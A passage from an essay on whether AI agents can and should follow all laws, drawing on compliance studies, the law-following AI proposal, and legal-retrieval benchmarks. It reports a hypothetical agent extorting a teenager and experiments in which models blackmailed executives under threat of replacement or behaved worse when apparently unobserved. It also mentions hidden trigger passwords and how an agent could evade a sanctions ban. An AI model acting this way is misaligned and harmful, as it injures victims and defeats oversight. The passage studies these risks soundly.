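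The violations the lawyers reported are better evidence than their opinions about what is possible, since they were describing their own clients and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But a company with fifty factories would count among the two-thirds with violations if it filed a single late report. The lawyers also knew about these violations, at least afterwards, so ignorance of the rules can't be the whole explanation. Companies also break rules because equipment breaks down, and sometimes because fixing it costs more than the fine.

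Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, reviews more recent data in *Next Generation Compliance* (2022). She argues that serious violations are common, with rates of 25% or more for most of the environmental rules that have good data. She blames the design of the rules more than their number. Her main example of good design is the acid rain programme, which made power plants measure their emissions continuously and pay an automatic penalty for any excess. Nearly all the plants complied, even though they had as many other environmental rules to follow as before.

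### Nursing homes under many rules and few

The Australian researchers John and Valerie Braithwaite studied the effects of the number of rules more directly, by comparing nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia around 1990. American inspectors had to check more than 500 federal rules, many of them very specific, and states added their own. Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, such as providing a homelike environment.

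The Braithwaites concluded that the Australian ratings were more reliable than ratings based on more specific rules, even though "homelike" sounds like a matter of taste and anyone can check whether a form has a signature. When a second inspector independently rated a sample of Australian homes, the two inspectors' total scores had a correlation above 0.9.

Their explanation was that nobody can keep 500 rules in mind during an inspection. American inspectors tended to look for a few familiar violations, which varied from inspector to inspector, and forget the rest. An Australian team had 31 standards, so it could discuss each one and talk to staff and residents before deciding.

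The comparison is uneven because the American evidence came largely from watching inspections and interviewing the people involved. The countries also differed in how they inspected, as well as in the number of rules. American inspection was more legalistic, and inspectors had to collect evidence that would survive a challenge. Agreement between two inspectors also doesn't show that they are right.

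Still, this is the best evidence that the number of rules itself causes trouble, though it concerns the inspectors more than the homes. If trained inspectors lose track of 500 rules, nursing home staff probably do too. The number of violations on a home's record also depends partly on who inspected it, so official violation rates under very detailed rules may be unreliable.

### How much is due to volume

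The table sorts the main findings by the most likely reason people broke the rule. These reasons are judgements, since few of the researchers asked people why they broke it.

| Violation | How common | Likely cause | Could volume explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences New Yorkers admitted | 99% of adults, over their adult lives | Choice | No |
| Speeding on British motorways | More than 40% of cars | Choice, with some inattention | No |
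| Copyright infringement | 83 a day, for one imaginary man | Not knowing or misunderstanding one broad rule | Hardly |
| Tax reported but not paid on time | 14% of the US tax gap | Cost or choice | No |
| Preparers leaving out side income | 12 of 19 visits | Mostly choice | Very little |
| Preparers claiming the wrong child | 3 of 10 visits | Misunderstanding | Partly, though the rule is also complicated |
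| Companies breaking environmental law | About two-thirds in a year | Cost, misunderstanding and accidents | Plausibly |

None of these studies lets us estimate what share of violations is due to the number of rules. In the cases with the best data, the number of rules seems to explain little, because people were breaking a few well-known ones. It is a more plausible cause of mistakes by regulated businesses and people claiming tax credits, but nobody has separated its effect there from that of complexity or cost.

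However, researchers mostly study well-known rules, which are the easiest to ask about, and don't ask about rules like the leash requirement in national parks. Violations of obscure rules could be very common without appearing in this evidence, so the evidence doesn't refute the view that everyone breaks the law unknowingly.

An experiment could estimate how much violation comes from not knowing or not understanding the rules. Researchers would recruit a few thousand small businesses in one trade, such as restaurants, and give a random half of them a short list of every rule that applies to them, with instructions for complying. A year later, auditors who didn't know which businesses had received the list would check all of them, on a promise that nobody would be punished. The estimate would be the difference in violations between the two groups. Before revealing the results, the auditors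 could also ask each owner whether she knew the rules her business had broken, what she thought they required, and what complying would have cost.

To isolate the effect of the number of rules, the researchers would also need to compare restaurants in places with many rules and places with few. More rules will usually mean more violations because there are more chances to break one, so the interesting question is whether people also become worse at following each rule, as the nursing-home inspectors seem to have become worse at checking them. Recruiting a representative sample would be the hard part, since restaurants that volunteer for an audit are probably cleaner than those that don't.

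## The view that AI agents should follow a limited set of laws

If people break rules even when they try to follow them, it may also be too much to expect an AI agent to comply with every law. One view is that an agent should reliably obey the most important laws, such as those against murder and extortion, and that its designers can be more relaxed about the rest.

In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that designers should build agents that refuse to break certain laws, no matter who orders them to.

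### Loyal agents and henchmen

In their terms, an agent is loyal if it consistently follows its principal's instructions and acts for her benefit. Designers still have to decide what a loyal agent does when its principal would gain from a crime. A law-following agent refuses, while an "AI henchman" commits the crime if doing so serves its principal's interests overall.

A henchman would break the law selectively. O'Keefe and his co-authors compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a police stop would hurt him far more than speeding would help him. The henchman might therefore seem law-abiding until it found a crime that was profitable and hard to detect.

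In one of their stories, set in 2028, a gang plants an agent in an online chat group for cryptocurrency investors. A 16-year-old called Kendall posts a screenshot showing that his $1,000 has grown to more than $100,000. The agent identifies him from an old email address and data it buys, then makes humiliating fake images of him. It threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over 90% of the money, which he does.

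Human henchmen already commit crimes for their bosses, but *Law-Following AI* gives several reasons why AI henchmen might be better at it. They wouldn't testify against their boss in exchange for a lighter sentence, and the boss might be able to erase their memories. They could also hide their crimes from the boss, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Many ordinary customers might also like an agent that breaks minor laws for them, so developers whose agents refuse could lose business.

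Proponents of this view worry most about governments' use of AI agents. In another hypothetical, a president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate a rival candidate. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order, and a strong reason to do so because they could be prosecuted. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. In a less dramatic example, a tax agency's AI agents pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of why. Suing afterwards often provides no remedy, because the state and its officials are immune from many lawsuits.

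### What the proposal does not ask for

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and his co-authors do not insist that agents "perfectly obey literally every law". They rank the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law above "more niche areas of law", but are uncertain exactly which laws agents should follow. They might also let an agent do something it thinks may be illegal, though they leave open how it should judge a doubtful act.

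A draft of *Law-Following AI* said that agents "should be permitted to run some amount of legal risk", but the final version is only "open to the possibility".

The set they have in mind is not necessarily small, because they also want the law to give agents duties "of similar breadth" to those of humans and to require designs that rigorously satisfy those duties. This is hard to reconcile with leaving out niche laws, unless agents would have many legal duties but designers would have to guarantee obedience only to the most important.

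Their footnotes give little support for limiting the set. For the claim that obeying every law may be too burdensome, they cite only *Over Ruled*, the book by Gorsuch and Nitze, and they introduce it with "cf.", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point by analogy. The analogy is loose, because the magician in that book got into trouble for breaking a rule about rabbits he had never heard of, and an agent might find such a rule in seconds. The burden of full compliance by agents would probably fall more on their users, who would have to wait for legal checks and put up with refusals. The book has no evidence on how large that burden would be, and neither do O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who call following every law "over-burdensome and impracticable".

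The footnotes on legal risk are more relevant. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt argued in 1985 that officials write some rules more broadly than anyone expects to enforce them, because broad rules are easier to draft and administer. The other works cited, by Christina Mulligan, Tim Wu and Bart Custers, are about the drawbacks of perfect enforcement. These works all concern human lawbreakers, but they suggest that an AI agent that obeyed every rule to the letter would be stricter than the people who wrote the rules intended.

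A better argument for a limited set of laws is that it would be a practical place to start. *Law-Following AI* calls for a "minimally viable" policy, which would prevent some of the worst outcomes without stopping people from experimenting with agents. Courts and legislatures could then fix its flaws. This argument works even if full compliance is fairly easy, because nobody has to decide which minor regulations agents must follow before banning agents that extort money.

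### Where the limit came from

O'Keefe first proposed the idea in a series of online posts in 2022. He defined a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a "defined set" of rules made by humans. He thought an agent designed simply to minimise lawbreaking would be too cautious to be useful, so he suggested that designers give legal risk a heavy weight and keep it at an acceptable level.

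One reader objected that many laws are obsolete or badly written, and that some are so broad that the police can choose whom to arrest. His example was loitering laws that police enforce only against poor and homeless people. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant that AI agents should follow every law. He said a critic would have to show that the laws worth following were too few or too unimportant to bother with in order to defeat the proposal.

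The reader then made a stronger objection. An AI that acts on human preferences will follow a law anyway if the law is a good idea in every situation, and forcing a well-designed AI to follow a law that is sometimes a bad idea will make the AI worse. O'Keefe answered that an AI can do exactly what its user wants without sharing any deeper human values. Kendall's extortionist, for example, does just what the gang asked. The reader's argument only works if designers can give an AI good values towards everyone, and O'Keefe thought it easier to start from law, because most of it is written down and it has procedures for settling disputes.

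Another reader thought it was a mistake to weigh legal risk against other goals. A chess program doesn't consider illegal moves, however useful they would be. He wanted agents to treat serious harms the same way, for example by ruling out any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. He guessed that O'Keefe had not taken this approach because there is too much law for anyone to comply with. A limited set of laws would avoid that problem, because an agent could refuse to consider a few serious crimes and weigh the risks of breaking other laws.

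### Ways to choose the laws

The most obvious way to choose the set is by seriousness. *Law-Following AI* contrasts murder with jaywalking, which are easy to rank, but other cases are much harder. The maximum sentence is a poor guide, since the law that prosecutors used against John Yates over undersized fish carries up to twenty years in prison. Whether an act is a crime is also a poor guide, since carelessly injuring someone can be serious but is often only a tort.

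Choosing laws by seriousness also keeps some of the vaguest rules, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which applies to much of what an agent does. With a limited set, an agent would not have to search for thousands of obscure regulations, but it would still have to work out what the broad rules require.

Another approach is to start with the settings where lawbreaking would do the most damage. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel strongly only about agents that exercise the government's most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They suggest that Congress fund such agents only if the government first proves that they follow the law. They have no firm view on private agents, because police and lawsuits already provide some protection against them. They would also probably exempt government agents with harmless jobs, such as designing information materials for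 national parks. This approach identifies which agents need to follow the law strictly, but someone still has to decide which laws those agents must follow.

The set of laws could also depend on the agent's role. Kolt and colleagues note that an agent that haggles over purchases for shoppers would be subject to different rules from one that works inside a government agency. Role matters because a rule that few people need to know can be central to one trade. For example, an agent that books freight for a chemical company needs to know how to describe acid on shipping papers.

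Finally, designers could borrow a list from legislators. Kolt and colleagues report that two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, refer to the risk of AI conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. Because elected representatives chose these crimes, the list has more authority than a company's would. However, the laws use it to describe a danger from AI models, and it would be a very limited code of conduct. The quoted list omits bribery, perjury and constitutional violations, for example.

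The table compares how the four approaches would handle some of the acts discussed so far, assuming that a role-based set includes serious crimes as well as the main rules of the agent's trade. The answers are judgements, because nobody has written out any of these sets in full.

| Would the agent have to refuse to do this? | By seriousness | Government first | By role | State list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
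| Extort money from a teenager for a gang | Yes | No, because it is a private agent | Yes | Yes |
| Audit the president's opponents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ship acid for a company without the required description | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Copy a photograph onto a client's website without permission | Probably not | No | Yes | No |

Supporters of the general idea can differ widely about which laws belong in the set, as the photograph example shows. Two papers that O'Keefe worked on treat copyright differently. *Law-Following AI* doesn't name it among the foundational laws, but Kolt and colleagues make it their first case study, in which an agent building a website has to check the licences for the content it uses.

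A set drawn only from existing law might also leave gaps. Kolt and colleagues warn that large numbers of agents could learn to get around safeguards that regulators designed to stop humans from manipulating financial markets. *Law-Following AI* accepts that some new laws will probably be needed specifically for agents.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's rule that its models must comply with applicable laws does not limit which laws count. On its face, it covers the leash rule as well as the law against murder. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists it among the platform rules in the February 2025 edition of the company's Model Spec. Platform rules rank above instructions from developers and users, so neither a business that builds on the model nor its customers should be able to turn this one off.

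OpenAI may want a broad rule for reasons that O'Keefe and his co-authors do not share. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives three goals for the document: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate". A company with that last goal should care about any law that could get it sued or banned, even if breaking that law would threaten nobody's life or liberty.

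Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original 2023 version contained principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. They say the 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts and gives more guidance on what to do when values conflict. They describe Anthropic's constitution as incorporating legal principles and the Model Spec as explicitly requiring compliance with the law.

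None of these accounts includes a list of the laws that matter most. It is also hard to tell how the companies apply their own rules because, according to Kolt and colleagues, detailed information about the role of law in designing these systems is not public. A model told to comply with all applicable laws might still treat theft much more seriously than jaywalking because of how the company trained it.

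### Who decides which laws count

Kolt and colleagues warn that designing AI systems to choose which laws to follow would be risky, because it could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and, in time, erode the rule of law. They are thinking mainly of systems that refuse to carry out unjust laws. They agree that an AI system should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they are less sure about cases such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with little political power.

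A limited set avoids part of this problem if a legislature fixes it in advance. The agent could not then choose which laws were in the set, and the same list would apply to everyone's agents. Officials already make similar choices about human lawbreakers, usually with less publicity, when they decide which offences to prosecute. Kolt and colleagues mention this comparison and treat choosing areas of law as an ordinary decision in designing an AI system.

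O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer law to developers' own ethical principles partly because law comes from a democratic process. They mention the backlash when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. But a developer that picks which laws its AI agents must follow is using its own values again, and might leave out the privacy or copyright rules that it finds inconvenient.

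Someone also has to decide how an agent should treat the laws outside the set. Without instructions, it could act like a henchman and obey them only when that suited its principal. This may be tolerable when the principal is a private business, because the laws still bind it. A restaurant whose agent ignores a food-labelling rule can expect a fine if an inspector notices, so the agent has a reason to follow the rule. The same behavior is much less tolerable when the principal is a government agency with immunity from lawsuits. A short list is therefore easiest to defend for private agents, although O'Keefe and his co-authors are most concerned about government ones.

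### Whether designers can make agents follow even a few laws

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. She thinks existing law shows how an AI agent could have duties without being a legal person. A Spanish investment fund, for example, is not a legal person, but it has its own tax number and assets, and courts can fine it. It also needs a regulator's approval before it can operate. An AI agent could have a similar status, with money set aside to pay for any harm it does.

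She mainly criticises O'Keefe and his co-authors for giving no technical reason to think it is easier to make an AI system follow the law than to make it follow anything else. She cites experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, in which researchers put 16 leading models in simulated companies. The models faced either a threat of replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets. Explicit instructions not to do these things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

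These results are a problem whether agents are supposed to follow every law or only a limited set. Blackmail is a serious crime that almost anyone would include in the limited set, so narrowing the set would not have helped. Developers have since replaced many of those models, though, and the results can't show how newer ones behave.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether agents should follow the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent that follows the letter may look for loopholes. To follow the spirit, it has to understand what a law is for, which she thinks requires the same contested moral judgements that the proposal was meant to avoid. This objection is weaker against a limited set of laws, because people hardly disagree about why extortion is illegal, though they disagree a great deal about the purpose of a tax deduction.

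O'Keefe and his co-authors already accept much of the technical criticism. *Law-Following AI* says that agents will not follow the law by default. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent behaves just as well when nobody is watching, or that it has no hidden password that turns off its legal limits. Partly because of these doubts, they want proof before the government uses such agents.

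Hernandez Delgado doubts that testing before release can provide that proof. She reports that in a 2025 study of 25 models, five more readily produced harmful output when they appeared to believe they were in real use rather than under evaluation. She wants regulators to keep monitoring agents after release and to test them again whenever their abilities or tools change. A limited set of laws would make this more practical, since testers could write hundreds of varied scenarios for each of twenty serious crimes but not for every federal regulation.

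Some evidence suggests that models can recognise serious crimes. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help with violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. But the requests were blatant, and she expects models to do worse when a user disguises the purpose or spreads the request over a long conversation. She thinks regulators should expect some violations even from a well-designed agent, as they would from a generally law-abiding professional, and should have ways to catch and punish these violations.

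## The view that AI agents can follow all the law because they can read it

If agents could follow all laws, designers would not need to pick a limited set. The argument that they could is that much of the trouble with having too much law comes from how slowly people read. Madison, Gorsuch and the 2025 executive order all contain complaints about laws that nobody has time to learn. An AI model can read a statute in seconds and look it up again whenever it matters, so it doesn't have to remember it.

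The argument is strongest for rules that people don't suspect exist. The magician in Missouri could have found the rule about his rabbit with a search engine, but it never occurred to him to look. People don't check the federal regulations before every ordinary activity because it would take too long. An agent could check every time, even when it has no reason to suspect a rule applies.

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that we should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. By "burden" he means the work of interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing reports, not the cost of changing what you do. So a café owner might learn for almost nothing that she needs a fire exit, but she would still have to pay a builder.

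Ohm's main example is the European Union's AI Act, which is as long as a typical novel. A model can summarise it in seconds and then help draft the technical documents, risk assessments and staff training that the Act requires. He admits that a model can't fix vague or contradictory provisions, and that it can't fully automate compliance with rules that require people to consult one another, such as a rule that a board must review a decision. His example also assumes that a company already knows the AI Act applies to it, whereas the magician didn't know that the law applied to him.

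### From hard-coded rules to reading the text

Researchers have tried to apply AI to legal reasoning since at least the early 1970s, as Kolt notes. For most of that time, the usual plan was for people to translate legal rules into a program by hand. COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, calls legal norms written in computer code "code-driven law". Payroll software is a familiar example. It gives the same answer every time, and an expert can inspect it line by line. But someone has to translate every rule and retranslate it whenever it changes, and nobody knows how to translate a phrase like "reasonable care".

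A language model can read both the statute and the facts in ordinary English, without translation. European copyright law lets owners opt out of some kinds of data mining if the opt-out is "machine readable". Website owners can tell automated programs to stay away with a small file in a fixed format, or they can say so in their terms of service. Ohm describes a photographer's lawsuit against the dataset maker LAION, in which a trial court in Hamburg, Germany, reasoned that ordinary prose can qualify as machine readable because current models can understand it. The photographer lost on another ground, so the remark did not decide the case. But if other courts agree, companies whose machines can read terms of service may have a duty to read them.

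*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) goes further and proposes a third form of law, the micro-directive. Lawmakers usually choose between a rule, such as a speed limit of 60 mph, and a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The rule is clear but sometimes wrong, for example in fog. The standard fits every situation, but drivers can't be sure what it requires. With micro-directives, lawmakers would set a goal, and a machine would work out what that goal requires in each situation and send each person a single instruction. A driver might see "47 mph" on her dashboard, and the number would change with the weather and the traffic.

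An agent that reads all the law and works out what to do next would produce something like micro-directives for itself. However, Casey and Niblett's micro-directives would come from the state, so a driver who obeyed them would comply with the law by definition. The agent's own directives would only be predictions about what the law requires. If a prediction is wrong, the agent's principal may still be liable, just as she would be after following a lawyer's bad advice.

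### What it costs to read the regulations

The Code of Federal Regulations contains about 107 million words, a total calculated from McLaughlin's report that it lost 611,419 words, or 0.57% of its text, in the first year of President Trump's second term. AI developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Reading the whole Code once would take about 143 million tokens. Prices vary widely between models and change often, but at an illustrative $3 per million tokens, the reading would cost about $430.

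A person would need more than three years of full-time reading, which would cost about $360,000 at $50 an hour.

The $430 doesn't cover federal statutes, state and city law, court decisions, or anything the model writes, which developers usually charge more for than what it reads. It also pays for only one reading. An agent that took a thousand actions a day and reread the whole code before each one would spend $430,000 a day. In practice, an agent has to search for the relevant rules, and it can miss some.

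Reading every rule once also doesn't reveal how the rules interact, the burden Ruhl and Salzman thought no amount of spending could remove. Suppose a model splits the regulations into 1,000-word pieces and checks every pair of pieces for conflicts. There are about 107,000 pieces and 5.7 billion pairs, so at the same price the comparison would cost about $46 million. A sensible search would skip most pairs, since rules about spearmint oil rarely conflict with rules about banks, but it would miss any conflict in the pairs it skipped.

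If AI agents can read the law easily, lawmakers might also write more of it. Ohm worries that lawmakers who know machines will handle compliance may write rules too complex for people to understand.

### How well models find the law

*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes STARA, a system that searches a legal code for every provision on a given subject. STARA splits the code into pieces of about 1,000 words. A piece may contain only the end of a sentence, so STARA attaches the beginning of the sentence, the headings above it and any definitions from elsewhere in the code. A keyword filter then removes clearly irrelevant pieces, and a language model judges whether each remaining piece is relevant.

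The researchers tested STARA against three human-made lists. They measured recall, the share of items on each list that STARA found, and precision, the share of STARA's results that were relevant.

| What STARA looked for | On the old list | New finds | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of the US Code that create crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 99.8% | 98% |
| Sections that require reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 99.5% | 96% |
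| San Francisco city commissions | 111 | 33 | 100% | 94% |

The old list of crimes came from *Count the Code*, whose samples were too small to rule out about 470 missed sections. STARA found 514 new sections, which is close to that number. Some of these are probably mistakes, because an error rate of 2% would make about 40 of STARA's results wrong, nearly all of them among the new sections.

These results support the view that machines can cheaply find law that people miss. The search for commissions took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing time, while Surani and colleagues estimate that having a person do it would have cost about $3,000. Two city employees who searched part of the code for about two hours found 60% and 86% of the known commissions in it.

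The precision and recall figures are less certain than they look. The researchers measured precision by checking only 50 results for each task. They also point out that STARA uses keywords, as human researchers do, so it may miss the same provisions as the people who made the lists, and those misses would not lower its measured recall.

Tools that were not built for this job did far worse. Surani and colleagues gave the search for federal crimes to OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research products, which found 4% and 14% of the known sections, respectively. A tool from the legal publisher Westlaw found 7% and listed 121 provisions that don't exist. Surani and colleagues published these results in 2025, so the scores may not reflect how well current versions perform. But a general research tool typically finds and summarises only some of the relevant documents, while an agent trying to obey every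 rule needs all of those documents.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, ran a harder test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the fifty states. One question was whether a state can deduct food-stamp debts from a worker's unemployment benefits. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months a year compiling these laws. Always answering "yes" would score 50%. STARA scored 83%, Westlaw's tool 58% and its rival Lexis+ AI 64%.

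Many of STARA's apparent errors were the lawyers' mistakes. STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the lawyers had answered "no", and when the researchers checked the statutes, they found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. For example, the lawyers had overlooked programmes in Maryland and Vermont that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. With these corrections, STARA's accuracy rises to 92%. The researchers did not recheck the cases where STARA and the lawyers both answered "no", so both could have missed some laws.

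Even 92% accuracy is low for an agent that has to get many questions right. If a task raised ten such questions and the errors were independent, the agent would answer all ten correctly only about 43% of the time. A Labor Department lawyer might do no better, but she doesn't usually make decisions for thousands of people at once.

### How well models apply it

Finding a law is easier than working out what it requires. Surani and colleagues also had STARA state what each criminal provision forbids, how serious the crime is and what the penalty is. It got all of this right for 76% of the provisions they checked. The same model got 28% right with only a basic prompt and without the attached definitions, headings and sentence openings. STARA ran on Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024 that is much weaker than today's best, so newer models would probably do better.

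A quick reader can easily misread a statute. In Utah's code, for instance, one subsection bars the state from recovering its legal fees if it overpays a worker through its own mistake, but another requires the worker to repay the money. Someone who read only the first might conclude that the worker could keep it. Afane and colleagues found that the commercial tools often made mistakes of this kind, such as treating a law on collecting child support as a law on collecting food-stamp debts.

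A Canadian study seems at first to show much better results. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, built ComplianceAgent, which scores texts from 0 (a grave violation) to 1 (fully compliant). They gave it thirteen legal instruments: three from Canada, four from Quebec, three from the city of Trois-Rivières and three international treaties. They then tested it on fifteen short texts, ten of which they had labelled as violations and five as compliant, and it classified all fifteen correctly.

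But the violations were blatant. In one text, a government bans all exports of medicine to an invented country called Vostaria, including essential medicines for civilians. Every violation scored 0.05 or less and every compliant text at least 0.90, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a doubtful case. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge this and calculate that a perfect score on fifteen texts is compatible with a true accuracy of only 80%.

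A bigger problem with citing the study in support of machine reading is that the model hardly read the law. When the system started up, it found the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" and summarised them. The model then received that same summary with every text. Like most people, it could probably have recognised most of the violations without any legal documents. The researchers did not test the model without the summary, so they can't say whether it helped.

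### Obstacles that are shrinking

An agent can't follow laws it can't access. STARA covers the US Code, the Code of Federal Regulations and the statutes of all fifty states, but the *Frequently Asked Questions* from RegLab, the Stanford group that runs it, lists only one city, San Francisco. STARA wouldn't help the web designer in Philadelphia with her city taxes. There is also a lot of local law. San Francisco's code and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, about half as many as the US Code.

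STARA doesn't search court decisions either. A designer who read only Pennsylvania's wiretap statute would not learn that a federal appeals court had applied it to a shop's website. In the unemployment test, STARA missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because those states had put them in regulations or policy documents, and it searched only statutes. A more intelligent model would not fix this by itself. The solution is for governments to publish their law, and courts their decisions, in a form that machines can search.

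Invented citations are more embarrassing but easier to catch. Afane and colleagues report that more than 400 court cases around the world have involved citations or statutes made up by AI tools, mostly general chatbots. A simple program can check whether a cited section exists before an agent relies on it. A real citation that doesn't support the claim, like the laws on child support, is harder to catch because checking it requires reading and understanding the section. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes and catch more of them.

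The law also changes constantly. The government updates its online edition of the federal regulations every day and generally keeps it current to within two business days. eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026) lists updates to five parts of the code on 7 May 2026, including the part that governs the marketing of spearmint oil. One of the changes took effect that day, although the government had published it the previous August. A model that relied on its training would get such rules wrong, but an agent can look up the current text, and rereading a few changed parts each day takes almost no effort.

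Expired law that stays in the code is a subtler problem. Vermont's statutes still contain a test for extended unemployment benefits that applied only to benefit years beginning between January 1988 and March 1993, even though the next subsection of the statute replaces it. Afane and colleagues found that many of STARA's remaining errors involved expired provisions, although their questions did not say whether expired law should count. A careful model that is given today's date and the purpose of the question should be able to avoid most of these errors.

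### Obstacles that remain

An agent could read every legal code in the world and still not know which ones apply to the job it is doing. Sometimes it is missing a fact. If the Philadelphia designer's agent doesn't know whether her client sells to customers in Germany, it can ask. In other cases, the law hasn't settled whether the location of the user, the server or the developer matters, so the agent can't look up the answer.

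The agent could follow the strictest rule that might apply. For example, New York generally allows people to record a call if one person on it consents, while Pennsylvania requires everyone's consent. An agent that records only when everyone consents complies with both laws. This is often a good solution, though it means the strictest state influences what happens everywhere else.

Reading the law only partly settles what open-ended standards such as "reasonable" require. A model that has read thousands of negligence cases may predict a court's decision better than most people can, and its predictions should improve. Legal scholars disagree about how well models now judge such questions. Kolt cites several studies on the use of AI in judging, including *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. But even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have to say that a case could go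 either way, because no court has decided the point.

An agent can often deal with a vague standard by doing more than it requires. If a shop has to clean up spilled milk within a reasonable time, an agent in charge of the cleaning robots can send one immediately. This doesn't work when being cautious means giving up something valuable. If a model correctly estimates a 70% chance that a court would call some copying fair use, the agent still has to either copy or not, and someone has to decide how much risk it should take.

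Conflicts between countries' rules are the hardest obstacle, as in a dispute between an Iranian bank and a German phone company. In November 2018 the United States put Bank Melli on a sanctions list and threatened to punish foreign companies that did business with it. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet services to the bank's Hamburg branch for about €2,000 a month. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, made about half of its revenue in the United States. Within two weeks, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the bank's contracts.

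However, a European regulation forbids companies in the EU to comply with certain American sanctions, including those against Iran. The bank sued. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation applies even if no American official has ordered a company to do anything. A company may cancel a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. The Court also told the German judges to consider whether keeping the bank as a customer would cause Telekom disproportionate losses, and to take into account that Telekom had not asked the European Commission for an exemption.

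An agent that managed Telekom's contracts could have found both sets of rules in seconds. It could also have helped by finding the exemption procedure and drafting the application. But while the Commission considered the request, the agent would have had to keep the bank connected and risk American penalties, or cut it off and risk breaking European law. Neither government accepts that the other's rules take priority. The relief the Court allows depends on whether the losses are "disproportionate", which is another open-ended standard.

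Better models would help companies notice such conflicts early and use whatever exemptions exist, but only governments can remove the conflicts. Telekom could cancel without giving a reason, and the European ban is hard to enforce when nobody can show why a company acted. An agent that read the judgment closely might notice this and could use it to evade the ban.

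## The view that strict compliance by AI agents would do harm

Some writers think it would be better if an AI agent sometimes broke the rules, even if it could find and follow all of them. Lawmakers write many rules expecting that people will occasionally break them and that officials will overlook most violations.

### Laws written for partial enforcement

Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes an interstate near his home in Maryland where anyone who obeyed the 55 mph speed limit would risk a rear-end collision. He calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". The strict limit satisfies the activists who want it, and drivers tolerate it because the police rarely enforce it.

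Perfect enforcement, which means detecting or preventing every violation, would upset this arrangement. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators probably wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcing them would take time and money. Suppose police issue a $200 fine for one speeding trip in a thousand. A regular speeder then pays an average of 20 cents a trip. If a machine catches every trip, she pays $200 each time, even though legislators have not voted to raise the fine.

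In August 2025, more than forty scholars met in Cambridge, England, to discuss law-following AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. They compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement and note that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of. They conclude that agents should probably not obey perfectly, "at least for many laws".

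The workshop's example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which regulators enforce selectively. If software monitored the whole internet for violations, rules that hardly anyone enforces would start to matter, including in cases where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement.

Something similar happened on a small scale in Germany in 2022. A Munich court awarded €100 to a man because a website he visited had loaded a font from Google's servers, which revealed his IP address to Google. A Berlin lawyer then sent letters demanding €170 to large numbers of website owners. His client had found them with a program that scanned the web for the same fault. The law had not changed, but the program made it easier to find people who broke it. Prosecutors later investigated the lawyer and his client for fraud and extortion.

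The objections to perfect enforcement that concern rigid rules also apply to law-following agents, but those that concern surveillance and punishment mostly don't. A system that catches every speeding driver has to watch all the other drivers too and can fine people more than they can pay, while a car that keeps to the limit does neither.

### The speed-limit experiment

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented an experiment called "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", which tested how people would turn a simple law into a program. They asked 52 programmers to write software that issued speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks and the same data, which consisted of the speeds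 recorded by a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of speed limits.

The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another to implement its intent. They gave the third group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

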